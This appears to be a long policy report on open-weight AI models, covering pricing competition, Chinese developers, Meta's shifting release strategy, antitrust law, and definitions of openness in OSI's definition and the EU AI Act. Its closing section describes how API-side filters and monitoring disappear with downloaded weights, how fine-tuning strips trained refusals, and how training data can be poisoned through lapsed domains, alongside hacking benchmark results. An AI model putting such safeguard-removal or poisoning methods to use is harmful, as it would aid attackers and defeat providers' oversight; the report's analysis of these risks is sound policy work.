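This pattern is what one would expect if open models were holding prices down. Luna, which had close open substitutes, got the largest price cut, while customers who needed the very best model had no cheaper alternative. The pattern also fits the idea that the threat of customers leaving can be enough to lower prices, since Ramp had found no visible loss of business at OpenAI or Anthropic shortly before the cuts.

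But the two American companies were also competing with each other. *What AI slowdown?* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they released cheaper models within hours of each other in September. Hindustan Times' *The AI Price War Is Heating Up* (2026) reports that both were preparing to sell shares to the public and needed to show investors a sustainable business. Small models may also have become cheaper to run. Chinese competition probably contributed to the price cuts, and OpenAI's choice of DeepSeek for its chart is good evidence that it was watching its Chinese competitors, but nobody has separated the effect of that competition from these other causes.

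If Chinese developers were selling below cost, the low prices might not last. According to DeepSeek's accounts for the first seven months of 2026, its API business had a gross margin of 83%, so its prices easily covered the cost of running its models. The company as a whole still lost 715 million yuan on revenue of 475 million, so its sales don't yet pay for developing new models. It was trying to raise about $7.4 billion from investors.

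### New developers near the frontier

NTIA expected open weights to do little for competition in training advanced models. It was right about closed developers, at least through 2025. Demirer and colleagues counted ten in April and ten in December. By December they also counted 75 open developers, but some of those had only adapted other companies' models, which costs far less than training one.

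The important newcomers are Chinese. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, which are not established technology giants, now sell models that compete with American ones, as do the much larger Alibaba and Tencent. Chinese open models rose from 1.2% of use in late 2024 to a peak of nearly 30% in 2025, according to ARY News' *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage*. Kimi K3 came close to the leading closed models at coding and agentic tasks. More companies are therefore near the frontier than in 2024, and their models are cheaper.

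It is less clear that open weights caused this. These companies still had to pay for chips, engineers and training. Publishing the results probably helped them win foreign customers, who can run a Chinese model on an American server without sending their data to China. Other developers could also study what they published. But neither benefit removes the fixed cost that worried Khan and NTIA, and a newcomer without hundreds of millions of dollars still cannot train a leading model.

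### A new dependence

Chinese companies have released the biggest and strongest open model in nearly every month of 2026, according to Hugging Face figures that Nolan cites. American alternatives from Meta and Thinking Machines Lab have generally been smaller and less popular. A start-up that chose open weights to avoid depending on OpenAI may therefore depend on Alibaba or DeepSeek for its next upgrade.

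The Chinese developers do compete with one another. Chu (2026) reported in *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* that the top five models on OpenRouter in one October week came from five different Chinese companies. By late November, two DeepSeek models handled 80 of the 210 trillion tokens, or 38%, though the lead on OpenRouter has tended to change every few months.

The bigger concern is that a single event could affect all of these suppliers. Beijing could restrict the release of new models, or Washington could ban American companies from using them. A chip shortage could delay every developer. Having five suppliers protects a customer much less when all five answer to the same government. American competition officials would also find it hard to impose a remedy on a company whose staff and data centres are in China.

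Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, model AI as something a country imports. They find that workers can lose their jobs when AI is cheap enough to replace them, then be harmed again if a supplier with market power raises the price of AI. Open weights give an importing country some protection against that price increase, at least until its copies become outdated.

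### Applications

Companies spent $37 billion on generative AI in 2025, including $19 billion on applications, according to Menlo Ventures (2025). Many of these products don't need the best model, and open models can do much of the work. On OpenRouter in December 2025, at least 90% of tokens came from models well below the top score, and users paid an average of only $0.17 per million input tokens for translation.

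Two companies have built legal products on open-weight models. Thomson Reuters adapted Alibaba's Qwen to build its own document-review model, which took over work that Claude had done. Harvey, a legal AI company whose investors include OpenAI, had previously customised closed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. It trained its Tenet model on top of Kimi K3 and said Tenet beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on complex legal tasks.

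Thomson Reuters and Harvey both became less dependent on a closed supplier, as Khan had hoped start-ups would, but neither is a new entrant. Thomson Reuters is a large, old company, and Harvey was already selling its product before it switched. Open models have almost certainly made some applications cheaper to build. It is plausible that they have also helped start-ups enter the market and lowered prices for the final customer, but nobody has published a count of start-ups that exist because open weights were available, or measured whether their customers pay less.

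### Does any of this reduce the power of large companies?

In *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (*Nature*, 2024), David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argue that openness alone does not disturb the concentration of power in AI. They examine the models, data, labour, software tools and computing power needed to build and sell AI. They accept that open models let outsiders inspect, reuse and adapt other people's work. But a company that downloads a model still has to rent computers, often from the same large firms it hoped to avoid. It usually lacks the training data, and it must find customers who already buy other software from those firms. They also conclude that large companies use talk of openness to influence regulation in their favour. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) discusses a similar criticism, "open washing",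 which holds that openness can strengthen the leading firms.

Much of the evidence supports skeptics of the competition case. Most of the new hosts compete to run the same models on expensive chips, and customers of open models usually keep paying OpenAI or Anthropic as well. The skeptics have more trouble explaining the rise of DeepSeek and Moonshot, two companies outside the American giants that have taken a large share of use on OpenRouter. But both still need chips, and Moonshot has gone to the three big American cloud companies to reach more customers.

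Supporters of open weights can reply that competition in applications is worth having whoever owns the data centres. A small law firm benefits from cheaper document review even if Amazon rents out the servers. But a cloud company could take the savings by raising its charges or copying the product. Competition between hosts makes it harder to raise charges but doesn't stop a host from copying the product.

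Better data could settle part of this disagreement. Economists could compare the prices of closed models before and after an open model of similar ability appears, using closed models without such a rival as a control group. They could also track new software companies, recording which models each company uses and how long it survives. Revenue and profits at each stage, from chips to applications, would show who keeps the savings. If most of the money still goes to a few owners of chips and data centres, Widder, Whittaker and West will have been right about power, even if customers pay less.

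## Why a dominant firm gives a model away

Meta has spent billions of dollars on AI and has given away several of its models to anyone who wants them, including its competitors. It can profit from this if it makes its money from something people use with the model. Nvidia, the cloud companies and some Chinese developers have similar reasons. These reasons matter to the competition case because a company that gives models away for profit may stop if it is no longer profitable.

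### Making a complement cheap

The software entrepreneur Joel Spolsky explained the strategy in a 2002 blog essay, *Strategy Letter V*. He argued that IBM, Sun and other large companies were paying programmers to write free software because it was a complement of what they sold. A complement is a product that people usually buy together with another one, such as petrol for a car or a hotel room with a flight. When flights to Miami get cheaper, more people go there, and the hotels can charge more. A company therefore wants the complements of its own product to be as cheap as possible. They are cheapest when many sellers offer versions that customers can't tell apart, which makes them commodities.

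IBM used this strategy with the PC, and then Microsoft used it against IBM. IBM built the machine from standard parts and published the specifications so that add-ins such as memory cards and disk drives would become cheap commodities made by other companies. But Microsoft, which supplied the operating system, was careful not to sell IBM an exclusive licence, and the PC soon became a commodity too. Hundreds of manufacturers made nearly identical PCs at thin margins, and each PC needed a copy of Microsoft's software.

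In AI, the two products might be a model and an application built on it. Suppose a customer will pay $20 a month for the pair. If the model's owner charges $12, the application's maker can charge at most $8. If the weights are free and running them costs $2, the application's maker can charge up to $18.

Competition among applications determines who gets the $18. If an application costs $3 a month to provide, a maker with no competitors can charge the full $18 and keep $15 as profit. When ten firms sell much the same application, the price falls towards $3, and the customer pays about $5 for something worth $20. So free models enrich an application company only if it has something its competitors can't copy, such as an enormous number of existing users.

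### What Meta gains

Meta has those users, and it earns nearly all its money by showing them advertisements on Facebook, Instagram and its other apps. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, gave his reasons for releasing the Llama models in a public letter of July 2024, "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward". He wrote that Meta's business wasn't selling access to models, so a free release did not cut into its revenue the way it would cut into a closed developer's. He also wanted Meta never to depend on a competitor for its models, because he had seen Apple's rules limit what Meta's apps can do on an iPhone. He expected outsiders to improve Llama and the tools around it. Meta had already saved billions of dollars by publishing its designs for servers and data centres, which other companies then adopted.

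Giving the model away therefore helps Meta's family of apps and the advertising in them. It hurts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which charge for models and cannot charge as much when a good one is free. Zuckerberg had a strong reason to make the release sound public-spirited, so his frankness about the money is fairly good evidence of his motives.

NTIA described other ways an open release can benefit a company. If many developers adopt its model, its technology may become the standard, which can push competitors out of the market. The company may also find opportunities to sell licences later. Meta found one quickly. According to a July 2023 report cited in NTIA's notes, it would charge the largest cloud companies for Llama 2.

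The strategy does not always work. Netscape gave away its web browser to sell server software, but the software never did very well. Spolsky also warned that a free product becomes a commodity only when people can switch to it without expense or effort, and that even tiny differences can put people off switching.

### Chips, hosting and Chinese models

Nvidia sells the chips that most models run on, so it gains when people run more models, whoever made them. When Meta released a small model called Muse Glimmer in August 2026, Nvidia promoted it to developers, saying it could produce 20,000 tokens a second on a single Nvidia chip. Google is the company most likely to lose, because it designs its own AI chips and runs its closed models on them. A customer who leaves Google's Gemini for an open model may well end up on Nvidia's hardware.

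Nvidia has less reason to want closed developers to fail, because OpenAI and others buy its chips in huge quantities. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post*, reports that Nvidia's chief executive shared the July open letter and commented that the world needs both closed and open frontier models. That position also suits a chip seller, which benefits from having thousands of smaller customers as well as a few giant ones, since a giant customer can bargain over price or design its own chips.

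But open models could also make chips interchangeable. Spolsky thought Sun had made this mistake with its own computers when it released Java, which let the same program run on any company's computer. Sun made its money from computers, and Java gave people less reason to buy them from Sun. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), that model comes with software tuned for AMD, Apple and Intel chips as well as Nvidia's, and it can run on two Apple desktop computers. Nvidia gains from a free model only as long as its chips remain the best or easiest way to run it.

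Cloud companies gain through hosting. In the $20 example, they collect the $2 cost of running the free model. When Microsoft agreed to offer Llama 2 in 2023, a reporter asked why it would support something that might reduce the value of OpenAI, in which it had invested heavily. A spokesperson replied that a choice of models would help extend Microsoft's position as "the go-to cloud platform for AI work", according to a news report that NTIA cites. Developers that sell models but own no cloud lose, and in this case they included OpenAI, Microsoft's own partner. Google's interests are more mixed, because if a cloud customer picks an open model over Gemini, Google loses the sale of a model but can still rent out the machines.

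Among the Chinese developers, Alibaba fits the pattern best, because a popular free model can bring customers to its large cloud business. DeepSeek and Moonshot have no such business, and they publish the weights of the same models they sell through their APIs, so each download could lose them a sale. They probably gain foreign customers and a reputation that helps them hire engineers and raise money. Moonshot's attempt to charge the cloud companies for hosting Kimi K3 suggests it wants more than reputation. In every case the main losers are OpenAI and Anthropic, whose customers now have a cheaper option.

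The Chinese government may also benefit. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that AI should be "a symphony of global cooperation", and offered 5,000 training places to people from developing countries. Lichtenberg points out that Xi was claiming the same openness as the American companies behind the letter. Free models make that claim easier to believe, but the speech is not evidence that Beijing funds or orders the releases.

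### Opening first and closing later

Khan used the phrase "open-first, closed-later" for the risk that a firm will attract developers with open models and then close the later ones. She explained that while the product is open, the firm benefits from the data users supply and from network effects, where each new user makes the product more useful to the others. She said the Justice Department alleged a version of this in its lawsuits against Google, as the FTC had against Facebook. The American Civil Liberties Union and others made a similar point to NTIA, adding that a large developer could stop releasing its models openly, knowing that smaller ones can't afford to carry on alone.

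Open-weight models fit this account less well than Facebook does. Facebook ran the service that outside apps connected to, so it could cut them off overnight. A developer that has published weights can only stop publishing new ones. It has no way to cut off people who run their own copies, and it learns little from them.

Meta released the weights of its Llama models from February 2023 until April 2025. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" because of the risks of superintelligence (Nolan, 2025). Meta's next major model, Muse Spark, arrived in April 2026 without public weights, which *Life After Llama* describes as a pivot away from the Llama strategy. At first outsiders could use Muse Spark only through Meta's apps or, if Meta selected them, a private test of its API. This made it even more closed than the models Meta's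 rivals sold, though Meta hoped to open later versions (Fortune, 2026).

In August Zuckerberg announced that Meta would "resume releasing some open source models soon", in an essay quoted in Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands*. Since then Meta has both published models and sold them:

| Model | Launch | How outsiders get it | Public weights |
|---|---|---|---|
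| Muse Spark | April 2026 | Meta's apps, and an API for selected partners | No |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | August 2026 | API and Muse Code, Meta's coding tool | Not at launch |
| Muse Glimmer | August 2026 | Download | Yes |
| Muse Wonder | 12 October 2026 | API and Muse Code | No |
| Muse Spark Open | 15 October 2026 | Download or outside hosts | Yes |
| Muse Ember | 9 November 2026 | API | No |

Muse Glimmer has 30 billion weights and can run on a laptop. Meta released it under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that allows commercial use (Meta, 2026, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*). Meta made it by distillation, training the small model on the outputs of its larger, closed Muse Spark (Nolan, 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*). Muse Spark Open has 816 billion weights and fulfils Meta's promise to publish a version of Muse Spark 1.2. Its licence has "limited commercial terms" that let many developers,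 but evidently not all, use it for free.

Three days before it published Muse Spark Open, Meta launched a better model, Muse Wonder. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) calls it and a larger version, Muse Wonder Full, the company's most capable models, and offers both through the API and Muse Code. Meta can't have published their weights when it released Muse Spark Open, since it called that model the most capable American open-weight model. Not all of Meta's cheaper models are open either. Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) offers Muse Ember, the smallest Muse model, through the API at $0.10 per million input tokens. The testing firm Artificial Analysis lists it as proprietary, according to TrustList's *Muse Ember* (2026).

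Zuckerberg's main argument of 2024 is weaker now that Meta sells access to models, because a free release can cost it revenue. The API also gives Meta data that it would not get from downloaded models. DataNorth's *Meta releases Muse Spark 1.2 and Muse Code* describes a "contributor" rate for customers who let Meta train on their requests and the model's answers. Meta charges them $0.10 per million input tokens instead of $1.25, and gives them a larger dollar discount on output tokens.

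Meta followed the sequence in Khan's strategy, opening first and then closing, but it was nowhere near dominant when it closed. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Muse Spark 1.1 trailed the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI on a coding test. Nolan suggests that the return to open weights in August may have been an attempt to regain momentum after recent models had fallen short, and to win support from users and the government. If so, Meta opened up because it was behind. A company loses more by giving a model away when more customers would pay for it, so Meta could be expected to publish less as its models improve. This danger differs from the one Khan described but leaves developers in much the same position.

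Safety could also explain some of the changes. Zuckerberg gave it as his reason for caution in 2025. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that an independent board will have the power to approve Meta's safety criteria for releases and review whether models meet them. A company might withhold its best model's weights because it wants to sell the model or because it thinks the model is too dangerous to publish, and outsiders can't easily tell which reason led to the decision.

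### How antitrust law might judge a free release

A competitor that sells models for $12 might complain that nobody can compete with a price of zero. Antitrust law calls unlawfully low pricing predatory pricing. In the textbook case, a big airline sells tickets below cost until a small competitor abandons the route, then raises fares to recover its losses. Under the US Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Brooke Group*, a plaintiff must prove that the price was below an appropriate measure of the seller's costs and that the seller had a realistic prospect of making the money back later.

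Whether free weights are priced below cost depends on which costs count. Copying the file costs almost nothing, so a price of zero roughly covers that cost. Training costs are harder to classify. If Meta needed the model for its own apps anyway, publishing it added only testing and documentation costs. But if a company spent $100 million on a model purely to give it away and ruin a competitor, a court might well count the $100 million, because the company could have avoided spending it.

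The second step would be hard for a company that has published weights, because it can't stop hosting companies from selling access to a model they have already downloaded, unless its licence lets it. A company that sells hosted access below the cost of running the model is much closer to the airline. It pays for the computing on every request, and it can raise the price whenever it likes, just as the airline can end its cheap fares.

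European law is tougher on dominant firms than American law is. European regulators don't have to prove that the firm could recover its losses, and a price that covers running costs but not total costs can be unlawful if it is part of a plan to eliminate a competitor. Internal emails about a release could therefore matter more in Europe than in America. But the rules normally apply to firms that dominate a market or, in America, are close to doing so, and Meta, though very strong in social media, has been a follower in models.

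One test of whether a release is anticompetitive is whether it would make business sense even if every competitor survived. By Zuckerberg's account, Llama probably passes, because Meta would get cheaper tools and avoid depending on a supplier even if OpenAI prospered. That is ordinary competition, even if it hurts companies that sell models. American courts have been reluctant to punish low prices in similar cases. In 2001 a federal appeals court found that Microsoft had broken the law to protect Windows, partly through contracts that kept rival browsers away from users, but it refused to condemn the company for giving its own browser away. By analogy, free weights would become suspect if they came with restrictive contracts, for instance if a cloud company could get a new model only by agreeing not to host a rival's.

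Stopping the releases later would probably be lawful too, because American law rarely obliges a firm to keep helping its competitors. Khan's example was Facebook's treatment of outside apps, which the FTC challenged in court. In 2022 a federal judge let the rest of the FTC's case proceed but not that part, because Facebook had dropped the policy in 2018.

The weights users already have protect them better than the law does. In the earlier example, a customer pays $20 for a model and an application. Suppose the developer keeps its next model closed, and that model makes the pair worth $25. The developer can charge at most $7 for it, because the customer can stay with the old model, which leaves $18 after running costs. If the old weights had never been public and there were no other substitute, the developer could charge up to $22 and still leave the application's maker the $3 it needs.

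highest price of the new model = value with the new model − (value with the old model − cost of running the old model)

The protection weakens as models improve. Once the newest model makes the pair worth $40, the developer can charge $22 even though the old weights are still free. Meta's developer site still listed Llama 3 and Llama 4 beside the Muse models in August 2026. A business that needs only what the Llama models can do has lost nothing, but one that needs the best coding model has to find another supplier.

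### Whether the motive matters

A company's self-interest doesn't reduce the existing benefits of its release. A start-up with a copy of Muse Glimmer can use it in its products whatever Zuckerberg hoped to gain. A commercial motive may even be more reliable than a charitable one, because shareholders will tolerate free releases for longer if they help sell advertisements or chips. Self-interest is a reason to distrust companies' testimony about their own releases, but prices and the number of hosts can be checked independently.

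A firm's motive for releasing models can change, so a start-up that needs a new open model every year can't be sure of getting one. The start-up is safer when several companies release models for different reasons, since a change that leads Meta to stop may not affect Alibaba. It is also safer if it needs only models a step behind the best, because developers earn less from those and so give up less by releasing them.

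The strategy also limits how much open weights can reduce the power of large technology companies in general. A company that gives away a complement expects to earn more from the product it keeps, and it will usually keep the one that competitors find hardest to copy. If free models cut the profits of OpenAI and Anthropic, some of that money will go to customers and some to Nvidia, the cloud companies and Meta, which were already among the most powerful firms in the industry.

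## What counts as open, and which parts of a model each camp cares about

Developers choose which parts of a model to publish and on what terms. Meta lets anyone sell products built on Muse Glimmer but puts commercial limits on Muse Spark Open. OLMo, from the American research institute AI2, comes with its training data as well as its weights. People call all three models open, but the label is a poor guide to whether a release will help a small company compete or help a criminal do harm, because that depends on the parts published and the terms attached.

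### Six things a developer can publish

The weights are the most valuable part for almost everyone. A start-up that has them can adapt a model for a few hundred dollars, and an attacker can use the same methods to remove the model's refusals.

Training code prepares the data and trains the model. It could save a rival developer months of engineering, but the rival would still have to pay for the chips. Few criminals could afford them, so the code is much more useful to a company or government than to a terrorist group.

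Most people who adapt a finished model never need its training data. A firm training its own model would want that data, and so would an auditor checking whether the developer had copied books without permission. Much of the data usually comes from the public web, so an attacker learns little from it. But if the developer publishes a list of the web addresses, an attacker could buy domains that have lapsed and put malicious text there for the next developer who rebuilds the dataset.

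Documentation explains how the developer built and tested the model and how to connect it to other software. A licence gives people legal permission to use, change and sell what they have downloaded. Businesses need that permission because they could be sued for breaching the licence, but somebody planning a biological attack has no reason to care about it. Finally, a developer can offer running access, which means running the model on its own machines to answer users' requests, without publishing anything.

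| Part | What it does for a competitor | What it does for an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Saves the cost of training, and the competitor can keep them for good | Lets the attacker run the model unseen and remove its refusals |
| Training code | Saves engineering time for a firm that trains its own models | Little, unless the attacker can afford to train a model |
| Training data | Helps a firm train its own model, and lets auditors check the developer's work | Usually little, though it can make sabotage of later models easier |
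| Documentation | Makes the model easier to judge and to build into a product | Little, though test results may show which harmful tasks the model does well |
| Licence rights | Lets a business sell products based on the model | Nothing, because the attacker can ignore the licence |
| Running access | Saves buying chips, but the provider sets the price and the rules | Lets the attacker send requests, which the provider can screen and block |

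### The Open Source AI Definition

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a nonprofit, maintains a test for open-source software that programmers widely accept. Anyone must be able to use the program for any purpose, study it, change it and share it, and the source code must come with it. An AI model has no exact equivalent of source code, because nobody writes the weights by hand. OSI consulted more than 100 people from 27 countries about what to require instead. It published version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition on 28 October 2024, according to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Open Source Artificial Intelligence Definition 1.0* (2025).

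The definition keeps the same four freedoms. It requires the developer to publish the weights, the complete code for training and running the model, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system".

The developer doesn't have to publish all the data. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, it must share whatever it legally can. If some of the data is on the public web or for sale, the developer must tell people where to get it. It must describe the data it can't share in enough detail for others to assemble a similar dataset. If that data is patient records, for example, a hospital should be able to do this with records from its own patients.

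Volunteers tested the definition on existing models. OLMo, Pythia (from the research group EleutherAI) and Google's T5 passed. Llama 2, Mixtral, Microsoft's Phi-2 and X's Grok failed because they lacked required parts, had unsuitable legal terms, or both. OSI does not treat these results as certification.

The main dispute is over the rule on what data a developer may withhold. FOSS Force's *Avoid OSAID* (2025) reports that critics from every part of the open-source community attacked this rule almost at once. Some also thought nobody should apply the term "open source" to AI. The Open Source Initiative replies that a stricter rule would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche. Its *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025) points out that patients may let a hospital train a model on their records without wanting the records published, and that European copyright law can allow a developer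 to train on a book but not to share it.

OSI has the better argument about modifying a model, since the people who turned LLaMa into Koala, Vicuna and Alpaca did not need Meta's original training data. Its critics are more convincing about inspecting a model. An auditor who suspects that somebody planted malicious text in the training data has to search the data itself and can't rely on a description of it.

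The definition has not settled what counts as open. Bruce Perens, who wrote the original definition for software, told FOSS Force a year later that companies were still calling models open source when they weren't, and that most AI vendors, most obviously Meta, had not accepted OSI's authority. Amanda Brock, head of the British group OpenUK, avoids the phrase "open source AI" where she can and would rather define openness separately for software, data and weights. When OSI appointed Duane O'Brien executive director in April 2026, FOSS Force's *Duane O’Brien Takes OSI’s Hot Seat* (2026) reported that the community was still concerned about the definition.

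OSI's definition does not help the misuse camp. A licence that forbids weapons research fails OSI's test, because people must be free to use the model for any purpose. OSI treats safety regulation as a separate issue. Full compliance might slightly help an attacker. The developer has to explain how it filtered the training data, which could reveal which papers on dangerous viruses it removed. OSI also suggests publishing copies of the weights saved partway through training, some of which may date from before the model learned to refuse requests.

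### The Llama licence

Meta called Llama 2 open source when it released the model in July 2023, but it added a condition for very large companies, and the *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* still includes it. A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users in the calendar month before a version's release must ask Meta for a separate licence, which Meta can refuse. Fortune (2023) described the clause as a move to lock out rivals and mentioned ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

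The clause harms start-ups less than it may seem to, because Meta counts users only at the release date. A company that grows past 700 million users later keeps its rights to the version it already has and would need permission only for the next one. The clause is aimed at companies that were already very large. It did not stop Google and Microsoft, both almost certainly over the limit in 2024, from hosting Llama models, but it did put Meta in a position to charge them.

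Other licence terms can harm competition more. The Llama 2 licence forbade using the model's output to improve a competing language model, a rule Meta later relaxed. That rule resembles the terms Khan warned of, which stop developers from using a model "to meaningfully compete in the marketplace".

Llama 4, which handles images as well as text, has an even blunter restriction. Meta's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct* (2025) withholds the main licence rights from people who live in the European Union and companies based there, with an exception for end users. A law firm in Paris may use an American company's contract checker built on Llama 4, but a start-up in Paris may not build one, so European start-ups lose the whole benefit that Khan described.

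A criminal in Paris can download the same file and ignore the licence. Llama 4 also has an acceptable use policy, which forbids spam, impersonation and much else, but NTIA observed that such rules can be hard to enforce. Meta could still threaten to sue a hosting company or app maker, which has a business to lose, for helping customers break the policy. That may reduce some ordinary abuse, but it would do very little against a terrorist group running the model on its own machines.

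A restrictive licence can remove much of the competition benefit of a release without reducing the catastrophic risk. How much it removes depends on the clause. A limit of 700 million users affects a few very large companies, while a ban on companies from 27 countries affects thousands of small ones.

### Europe's exemption for open models

The European Union's AI Act excuses free and open-source models from some paperwork, so developers have a practical reason to care about definitions. The Act has rules for general-purpose AI models, a category close to foundation models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can produce language, or turn text into images or video.

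The provider of such a model must usually do the following:

- keep technical documentation for regulators
- give documentation to companies that build on the model
- adopt a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a summary of the training data
- appoint a representative in the EU, if it is based elsewhere.

Providers that release a model as free and open source don't have to supply either kind of documentation or appoint a representative. They still need the copyright policy and the data summary, because published weights reveal little about where the training data came from.

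The European Commission (2025) explained who qualifies in guidelines published that July. The provider must publish the weights, the architecture and information on using the model. The licence must let everyone use, change and redistribute it. A licence does not qualify if it bans commercial use or requires extra licensing for companies above a certain number of monthly users. Llama's licence has such a requirement, with a threshold of 700 million monthly users, though the guidelines do not name Llama.

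The provider can't charge for the model either. The guidelines treat some indirect methods as charging, such as showing paid advertisements on the only site that hosts the model, or collecting personal data for anything except security. The provider may still sell optional support or a premium version. Muse Glimmer's Apache 2.0 licence should meet these conditions, but Muse Spark Open probably does not because its commercial terms are limited.

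The European Commission is more flexible than OSI on safety. A licence may forbid uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, as long as the restrictions are proportionate and don't single out particular groups. The provider may also verify people's identities before they download the model, but the licence must let those people redistribute it, so any verified user can lawfully post a copy for everyone else.

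The European and OSI tests can therefore give opposite results. Weights under Apache 2.0 can qualify for the European exemption without any training code, but OSI would never accept a model released without it. BLOOM, from the BigScience research project, would probably pass OSI's test if its licence didn't forbid a list of harmful uses. The Commission might well accept those restrictions.

The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of the most powerful open models therefore gain nothing from it. For other developers, the benefit is modest. It could matter to a small laboratory with no lawyers, but it gives a company like Meta little reason to drop a clause it values.

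The EU amended the Act in July 2026. The changes listed in Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) include later deadlines for high-risk uses of AI and a ban on apps that make fake nude images of people, but none alters the open-source exemption. On 2 August the Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The guidelines are not binding, so a developer that disagrees with the Commission about its licence could go to court.

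### Why American officials spoke of weights

Khan avoided the dispute over definitions. She said in July 2024 that the software meaning of "open source" "does not translate neatly to AI", and that the FTC would use the term "open-weights models" as a starting point. This also let her treat licences as a separate problem.

NTIA had less choice about its focus, since Biden's order told it to study models with widely available weights. But the focus also made sense because anyone with the weights can modify a model and run it privately without first paying to train it, as they would have to with only the code or data.

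Some of the groups that advised NTIA disliked the focus on weights or a single dividing line. The Open Technology Institute (2024), part of the think tank New America, wanted a broader idea of openness. The Abundance Institute (2024) expected dozens if not hundreds of degrees of openness and thought it difficult, if not impossible, to draw a principled line between open and closed. The Linux Foundation has proposed three grades of openness. OSI insists on a single threshold because lawmakers who write special rules for open-source AI need to know which models the rules cover.

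OSI is right that a legal exemption needs a threshold, but different laws can use different ones. The threshold should depend on whether strangers can obtain a dangerous model's weights if the law is meant to prevent biological attacks, and on whether start-ups may sell what they build with the model if the law is meant to help them. Using the phrase "open source" for both thresholds would make each law worse.

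### Would better licences satisfy both camps?

If the competition camp mostly wants commercial freedom and the misuse camp mostly fears dangerous capabilities, the two may disagree less than they seem to. Llama 4 is some evidence for this. It disappoints the competition camp because European companies can't build on it and Meta alone decides the terms, the kind of control that Slater objected to, and the misuse camp because anyone can remove its refusals. If Meta dropped the European exclusion, start-ups would gain and attackers would be no more dangerous, because they can already get the weights.

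OLMo gives the competition camp nearly everything it could want from a release. Businesses can use it freely, newcomers can study the whole training process, and auditors can search the training data. AI2 has no more control over criminals who download OLMo than Meta has over Llama's users. The misuse camp can tolerate this because OLMo is not among the most capable models, but that also means it puts little pressure on the price of Claude or GPT.

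If AI2 released a model that could hack as well as the best closed models, start-ups would have a much stronger alternative to OpenAI and Anthropic, but attackers would also have a powerful hacking tool. Changing the licence or keeping the training data secret would not stop the attackers, because the ability is in the weights. The two camps would then directly disagree about whether to release the weights.

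The two camps could agree on much below that level. Neither has much reason to defend licences that shut out small companies, or to oppose better documentation. Publishing a powerful model's data and code while withholding its weights is a more doubtful compromise. Auditors could check the developer's work, and rivals with enough money could train a similar model. But a start-up facing a price rise would have no model to switch to, and a hostile government with enough chips could also use the data and code to train a similar model.

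## What a malicious user gains when weights are released

A malicious user who downloads a model gets a copy that its developer can't monitor, filter or switch off. How much this helps depends on what the model can do. In 2026, one open model took over a weakly defended test network without human help, and the best open models matched the hacking skills of closed models released about four to seven months earlier. The evidence on biological weapons is more limited and comes mostly from older models.

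### Safeguards that disappear with a download

According to the reporters Baptista and Chen, Z.ai said it screens risky requests to GLM-5.3, monitors the model's work, and has trained the model to reject malicious tasks. The screening and monitoring happen on Z.ai's computers, outside the model. A customer of Z.ai's API has to get past all three protections, but someone who runs the weights on a private server faces only the trained refusals.

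| Safeguard | What it depends on | On a private copy |
|---|---|---|
| Request filters | A program between the user and the model | The user simply doesn't install one |
| Monitoring | A provider that can see the requests | Only the user sees them |
| Account bans | Customers who need an account | There is no account to ban |
| Later fixes | Control over which version people use | The user can keep the old version |
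| Trained refusals | The weights alone | They last until the user removes them |

Anyone who has a model's weights can often reverse its trained refusals easily, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for the British government. OpenAI researchers had shown this a year earlier with gpt-oss, an open-weight model that the company was about to release. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues gave the model some further training, after which it refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its general ability (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). A criminal may not have to do this work, because other people have published "uncensored" versions of many open models.

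Often a malicious user doesn't need to remove a model's refusals, because the model doesn't refuse the request in the first place. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's American counterpart, tested GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most of 30 requests with an openly malicious purpose, but none of ten tasks that involved writing an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a software flaw. Those tasks didn't mention a victim, and a professional hired to test a company's defences would ask for the same thing. A provider that can see the rest of a customer's activity has some chance of telling an attacker from a professional, but the model alone has very little.

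Companies that host open models can screen requests and ban customers too, so use of these models is sometimes supervised. But a criminal can look for a host with looser rules, or rent a server and run the model there.

### How far open models lag at hacking

AISI compared open and closed models on 70 short tasks, such as attacking a web application or working out what a program does without its source code. The easiest 18 needed some technical background, and the hardest eight were for specialists with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

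A longer test, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 computers. The attacker starts with a foothold in the network and must complete 32 steps in order, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older, and typically stalled at step 11.

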